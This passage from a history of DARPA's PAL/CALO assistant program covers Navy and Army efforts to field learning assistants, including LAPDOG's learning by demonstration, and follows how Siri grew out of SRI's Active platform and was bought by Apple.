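The Navy approved new software by weighing its cost against its benefits, which it measured by whether the software met written requirements. A PAL assistant might not meet them on delivery because it was supposed to learn much of its job afterward. Nobody could specify how long that would take, and the assistant would keep changing. Lange and colleagues, who worked at a Navy systems center and the Naval Postgraduate School, explain that this conflicted with engineers' usual expectation of stable software.

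They also expected a new assistant to slow its user down at first. If it learned quickly, the user would soon work better than before, but if it learned too slowly, the user might abandon it or, in the worst case, keep using it while performance continued to fall.

Lange and colleagues proposed preparing assistants in a "boot camp". Programmers would first give an assistant basic knowledge, and it would then learn from simulated military operations before the Navy deployed it. Evaluators could test it between these stages, so the Navy could measure its performance before approving it, but the tests could not guarantee how the assistant would behave after months of further learning.

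The researchers tested the idea only in a computer simulation. They varied how much the assistant knew when it left the boot camp and gave the simulated user ten different strategies for sharing work with it. An assistant that knew about 20 to 30 percent of the relevant tasks and concepts could keep the user from abandoning it, even with some of the weaker strategies. Broad but incomplete knowledge was often better than complete knowledge of a few tasks, because other tasks might come up first.

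The user's strategy had the largest effect. The best results came when the user spent the time saved by the assistant on teaching it more. The simulated user always followed this rule, but busy officers might prefer to use the time for other work or sleep. When the Army tried teaching by demonstration, its users were generally unwilling to demonstrate a task more than once.

### Learning by demonstration in the Army

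The Army already used Command Post of the Future every day at hundreds of command posts. Staff could combine maps, tables and charts in almost any way, but the system had few built-in procedures, so even routine work took many clicks. For example, after an event such as the loss of an aircraft, staff would create a "storyboard" with a map, the main facts, the likely effects and the recommended response. Creating the outline alone could take many minutes.

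SRI and General Dynamics added LAPDOG, CALO's system for learning procedures from demonstrations. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues (2012), in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment*, expand on their earlier account, *Learning by Demonstration Technology for Military Planning and Decision Making* (2011), and explain how it worked:

1. The software recorded a user's actions at the level people would describe them, such as centering a map on an object. Recording every small change in the data had produced long procedures that were hard to understand.
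2. LAPDOG looked for places where the result of one action supplied the input for another, and replaced the particular items with variables.
3. Some connections did not appear in the recording. If a user read details in an incident report and typed them into a message, LAPDOG tried to infer which parts of the report they came from.
4. It turned repeated actions into loops. Soldiers found this feature difficult, partly because selecting a collection of items required unusual gestures on the screen.

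Several procedures could fit a single demonstration, so LAPDOG used rules of thumb to choose among them, such as favoring shorter procedures and taking information from the most recent source.

The developers also let procedures start automatically at a set time, when particular data changed, or when something changed in a chosen area of the map. For example, a storyboard outline could appear as soon as someone recorded an event. These triggers could start hundreds of procedures at once, whereas the office assistant had usually run only a few. The developers had to rebuild the software that connected LAPDOG to the command system.

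The Army's early assessments were enthusiastic. After a demonstration at Fort Stewart in October 2006, Captain Daniel Kent of the 3rd Infantry Division predicted that PAL could save "countless man-hours". In an Army evaluation in December 2008, users stressed that the software "saves time and that time equals lives", and the Army recommended adding it to the standard system.

In May 2010, a unit used the software during a three-week exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. The Army then surveyed the soldiers and the experienced observers who had overseen the exercise, and concluded from their answers that PAL had significantly improved the unit's work and sometimes cut hours of work to minutes. This is weaker evidence than the RADAR test, because no comparable group did the same work without PAL. The unit had also helped to develop the procedures it used, so it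 was better prepared than most.

The Army wanted the software sooner than planned, and the developers had about nine months to get it ready. They decided not to give ordinary users access to its learning features, partly because a soldier might teach the software a procedure that damaged important data or disrupted the system. Units also changed personnel so often that few users had enough training to foresee the effects of what they taught it.

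Trainers and support staff taught the software the procedures instead and put them in a shared library. Soldiers could run them but could not change them or add their own. This avoided much of the difficulty the Navy had identified, since the software changed only when trained staff changed it. It also meant that most soldiers did not have the kind of assistant PAL was meant to produce, one that learned from its user.

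Even so, the people who built the library, most of whom were not professional programmers, could provide a requested change in days or weeks, while a normal new release of the command software took about 18 months. DARPA had wanted software that could adapt without constant reprogramming, and the arrangement came close, although people still had to decide what to change and demonstrate it.

A team took the new version to Iraq and then Afghanistan for about six months from late summer 2010, spending two to five weeks at each installation. The team first asked how each unit worked, because units kept their own data and followed different procedures. Even a simple procedure might refer to a table of events that existed only in the database of the unit that created it, and experts had to redirect these references by hand.

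Some units welcomed the software, and one gave the team a standing ovation. Another, which was about to leave, had little interest in learning a new way of working. Simple tools spread most easily. One soldier could create a storyboard in a few clicks while colleagues still made theirs by hand, and the results looked similar. A more powerful tool for managing reports of significant events was less popular because everyone involved had to switch to it at once. The team later changed it so that soldiers could use parts of it separately.

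When Myers and colleagues published their 2012 account, they were still working to give all users access to the learning capability. They had built an editor that let people inspect and correct learned procedures, and safeguards that could detect a procedure likely to fail or a loop with far too many repetitions.

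## How Siri came out of SRI and went to Apple

While some SRI researchers adapted PAL for command posts, SRI was also looking for a way to sell assistants for mobile phones. Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures group, and Bill Mark, CALO's principal investigator, had started a separate project called Vanguard to study the mobile phone business. *The development of Siri and the SRI Venture Creation Process*, by Winarsky, Mark and Kressel, dates Vanguard to 2002, the year before DARPA awarded the CALO contract. HuffPost's history of Siri gives 2003.

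### From Vanguard to a company

Phone companies were earning less and less from voice calls and expected data services to make up the loss, but customers were not using those services nearly enough. Mark told Xconomy that he and Winarsky thought this was because the services were too hard to use. People in the industry agreed, and some companies began to sponsor research at SRI. Winarsky and Mark's case study cites market research in which a quarter of smartphone users gave up each time they had to click through another screen. At that rate, fewer than a third would remain after four screens.

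Vanguard produced a prototype assistant that did less than CALO but was more practical. Adam Cheyer worked on both projects. In 2006 he asked to lead a third, called Active, a lightweight platform for assistants that use web services. SRI paid for it from its own funds. Cheyer built Active with a team that included Didier Guzzoni, his doctoral student from the Swiss university EPFL.

In 2007 SRI offered Motorola a license for assistant software. Dag Kittlaus, who headed the group developing Motorola's next major phones, supported the idea but could not persuade the company to adopt it, and Motorola soon broke up his group. Kittlaus then joined SRI as an entrepreneur in residence, a prospective chief executive who works at the institute while a new company takes shape.

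SRI's commercialization board, which funds such ventures, was not convinced at first. When the team presented its plan in June 2007, a few members supported it, several abstained and one voted no. They doubted that people would talk to a phone, and Kittlaus had never run a company. The board agreed to pay for more work if the team kept improving the plan and built a demonstration. The extra work cost SRI $215,000 over six months.

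Kittlaus, Cheyer, Guzzoni, Winarsky and Mark settled on their main idea at a two-day retreat in Half Moon Bay, California. They would build a "do engine", which would book a hotel or find a film for people instead of giving them links to read, as a search engine does. Software could not yet understand requests on every subject, so they limited the first version to travel and entertainment. The company would earn a commission on bookings. They nicknamed the assistant HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but later named it Siri as a tribute to SRI.

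### The founders, the license and the investors

Kittlaus became chief executive and Cheyer vice president of engineering. Cheyer had been reluctant to leave SRI and doubted that CALO's research could support a profitable business. The third founder, Tom Gruber, became chief technology officer and led the design of the user experience, according to his own page, *Technology and products designed by Tom Gruber*. SRI dates the spinoff to 2007, while Winarsky and Mark put the company's launch in January 2008.

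The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made the arrangement possible by giving universities, small businesses and nonprofits the rights to inventions they make with federal money. The federal government pays for more than 80 percent of SRI's research, so the law covers most of what the institute produces. Although DARPA had paid for the research, SRI could license software from CALO to Siri in return for a stake in the company, which would give SRI a share of the proceeds if someone bought it.

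Many venture capitalists were wary. The smartphone market was still small, and a few would invest only if Siri switched to personal computers. Others asked why this team should succeed where earlier teams had failed. Menlo Ventures and Morgenthaler Ventures nevertheless led a first round of $8.5 million in 2008. A second round of $15.5 million in late 2009 brought the total to $24 million. The company's pre-investment valuation rose from $10 million in the first round to $50 million in the second, partly because Verizon had agreed to put Siri on its Android phones.

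### How Siri answered a request

In *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (2007), Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer presented Active as a simpler way to build an assistant. They judged CALO, whose components used eleven programming languages, too complex for any single developer to work with. Many other assistants had one program to interpret language and another to reason about the task, so developers had to change both programs and the connection between them to add a feature.

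Active combined the two. An ordinary ontology only describes things, for example by recording that a restaurant has an address, a cuisine and a price range. In an Active Ontology, each concept also has rules that run when relevant information arrives, so the same diagram both describes the subject and does the processing.

The 2007 paper uses a meeting scheduler as its example. Gruber (2010), in *Big Think Small Screen*, a talk he gave a week before Siri's release, demonstrated the finished app with the request "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office." Together, the two accounts show how such a request would pass through the system:

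1. **Speech to text.** The phone sent the recording to a server, where software from Nuance, an earlier SRI spinoff, turned it into words. Users could also type.
2. **Words to concepts.** The concepts formed a tree. At the ends of its branches, "sensor" nodes checked the words and rated how likely each was to have a particular meaning. One would recognize "Italian" as a cuisine and another would recognize "near my office" as a location. The meeting scheduler had a simple rule of this kind, which treated the word after "about" as the meeting's topic.
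3. **Concepts to a command.** "Gathering" nodes combined these pieces into a structured object, here a restaurant search with a cuisine, a location and a quality. Where several interpretations were possible, such as a restaurant or a film, a "selection" node chose the one with the highest rating.
4. **Missing details.** Siri replaced "my office" with an address it had stored for the user, and it could take the time and the user's position from the phone. The links in the tree marked some details as mandatory, so the assistant could ask for any that were still missing. The nodes also remembered the conversation. After Gruber asked about events nearby, he needed to say only "How about San Francisco?" to repeat the search there.
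5. **Calling web services.** A "broker" chose services that could help. For an action that should happen only once, such as sending a message, it tried them one at a time until one succeeded. To collect information, it called several at once. Gruber's request used eight services, including Yelp, Citysearch, Google Maps and OpenTable.
6. **Merging the results.** Siri worked out which entries from different services referred to the same restaurant and combined them into one list. The first result was La Pastaia, which was close to Gruber's office and which reviewers had called romantic.

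This method did not depend on analyzing a sentence's grammar, so it could handle fragments and some misheard words. It worked only for subjects the developers had modeled, but Siri could pass other requests to a search engine. Gruber's demonstration was a recording of requests he had chosen, so it is evidence that Siri could answer them, but it does not show how often Siri succeeded. He told the audience that speech recognition and language understanding still made frequent mistakes.

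Speech was a late addition to Siri. The 2007 scheduler read instant messages and email, and Winarsky told Xconomy that the company had expected to launch Siri with text only. Commercial speech recognition then became good enough to use, and the iPhone 3GS of June 2009 provided the processing power and bandwidth the team needed. Both advances came from other companies' work rather than from CALO.

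### What Siri left out of CALO

Mark called the model that Siri took from CALO a "contextually aware system", one that has some information about its user and what it can do in a particular setting. CALO and Siri applied this idea very differently.

| | CALO | Siri app, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Office computer | iPhone, with the processing on remote servers |
| Tasks | Email, meetings, documents and office procedures | Restaurants, films, events, travel and taxis |
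| Sources of knowledge | The user's own messages, files, calendar and meetings | 42 web services and models written by developers |
| Learning | Continuous, from ordinary use | Stored some personal details; broader learning planned |

Unlike CALO, Siri did not build a knowledge base from the user's email and files, transcribe meetings or learn procedures from demonstrations. It did not need CALO's Markov logic either, because Active had no collection of learning programs to reconcile and just compared the ratings of different interpretations.

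The largest omission was learning in the wild, which DARPA had made the purpose of PAL. Siri's founders intended to add CALO's learning abilities so that the assistant could give personal advice and offer information before anyone asked. Cheyer's engineers were still adapting the learning technology to phones in 2009. In his January 2010 talk, Gruber discussed learning a user's preferences mostly as something Siri could start to do. The released app relied mainly on knowledge that programmers supplied.

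This made commercial sense because a free app had to be useful the first time someone opened it, before it could learn anything about them. Searching for a restaurant also requires knowing far less about the user than deciding whether a meeting can go ahead without a colleague.

### Apple's purchase and the relaunch

Siri released its app on February 4, 2010, after a trial with a few hundred people. About 200,000 people had downloaded it by the end of the first weekend. It earned only a few thousand dollars, because people mostly asked for things that were free.

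Within weeks, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, called Kittlaus and invited the founders to his house. Most of Siri's board wanted the company to stay independent, but its business model was unproven and companies such as Google could build competing assistants. The founders and their staff also wanted to work for Jobs.

Siri was about to deliver its Android version under a contract with Verizon worth more than $20 million, and Jobs wanted to prevent the delivery. If Siri missed the deadline while still negotiating with Apple, it could lose the contract and much of its bargaining power. Winarsky and Mark recall that Apple closed the purchase at 9:30 a.m. on April 11, half an hour before the delivery was due. Apple did not disclose the price, which press reports put at $150 million to $250 million. SRI's share was the second-largest financial return in its history, after Nuance.

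Apple relaunched Siri in October 2011 as part of the iPhone 4S. The new version spoke its answers, which the original app had only displayed, and supported more languages. It also connected to about a dozen of the phone's own functions, including the calendar and email. But Apple disconnected most of the original app's 42 outside services. For example, iPhone owners could not book a restaurant table through Siri again until 2012.

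Industry insiders told HuffPost that Apple's size made it harder to reach agreements with so many companies, since deals that a startup could make quickly now involved lawyers and long negotiations. Apple also had to adapt Siri for nearly 100 countries. As a result, many more people could use Siri, but for fewer kinds of task. In a December 2012 test, the investment bank Piper Jaffray found that Siri understood 91 percent of queries and answered 77 percent correctly.

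Kittlaus left Apple three weeks after the relaunch and Cheyer about a year later. Gruber was still there in early 2013. Cheyer went on to found Viv Labs, another assistant company, which Samsung bought in 2016, and by 2024 he was a vice president for AI at Airbnb. Winarsky, who had sat on Siri's board, later said in Quartz's *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can’t do* that he was surprised by how little Apple's version could do.

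Apple has since rebuilt the assistant. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next foundation models, the large AI models behind Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). The new version, Siri AI, was released with iOS 27 on September 14 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers (Miller, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, 2026). Siri AI can act across the whole system and use information from the user's messages, emails and photos (The Decoder, *Apple Intelligence gets a second go*, 2026). In that respect it is closer to CALO than the 2010 app was, although the technology is very different.

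### The dispute over credit

Brachman, Gunning and Burke write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that PAL "produced Apple's Siri", though they acknowledge that CALO's capabilities went well beyond what Siri used. Brachman and Gunning helped run the program they are judging.

Cheyer's view carries more weight because he was a chief builder of both systems. In the same article, he writes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's "sustained vision and leadership". But he credits decades of DARPA funding for speech recognition, machine learning and other fields, not just PAL.

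Winarsky told Xconomy that SRI had licensed only a small part of CALO's intellectual property to Siri, though he did not say which part. The history of Active supports his account. Winarsky and Mark call Active the core technology of Siri and say that SRI funded its initial development internally. In their 2007 paper, Guzzoni and colleagues thank SRI and the Swiss National Science Foundation for support, but not DARPA.

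Funding does not show where the ideas came from. Cheyer was CALO's chief architect when he developed Active, and he counts Active among the lighter versions of CALO. Some of the ideas were older than both projects. Cheyer had built prototype assistants at SRI in the 1990s, and Active's method of choosing services resembled that of SRI's earlier Open Agent Architecture, which he had also helped create.

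Press accounts give Vanguard a larger part in Siri's origins than DARPA's managers do. HuffPost reports that it was Vanguard's prototype that impressed Kittlaus while he was at Motorola. Vanguard identified the market and the device. Winarsky and Mark had reason to promote Vanguard because they started it, but Mark also led the research on CALO. He told Xconomy that the basic concept of Siri combined CALO's office assistant with the need for help on mobile phones.

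Wade Roush, who wrote Xconomy's history, suggested to Winarsky that $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on technology that Apple had now taken in-house. Winarsky replied that developing it further might have cost the government billions, but that consumers would now pay for that work and everyone could use the result. He added that Apple did not own most of what CALO had produced and that SRI was preparing another spinoff.

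The second part of his answer is stronger. By early 2013, startups were using CALO's research for assistants in travel, banking and education. Apple acquired the central patent, *Method and Apparatus for Building an Intelligent Automated Assistant* (Cheyer and Guzzoni, 2014), but it covers Active, whose initial development SRI had funded itself. Winarsky's claim that everyone could use the result is harder to accept, because Apple canceled the Android version and kept Siri for its own devices.
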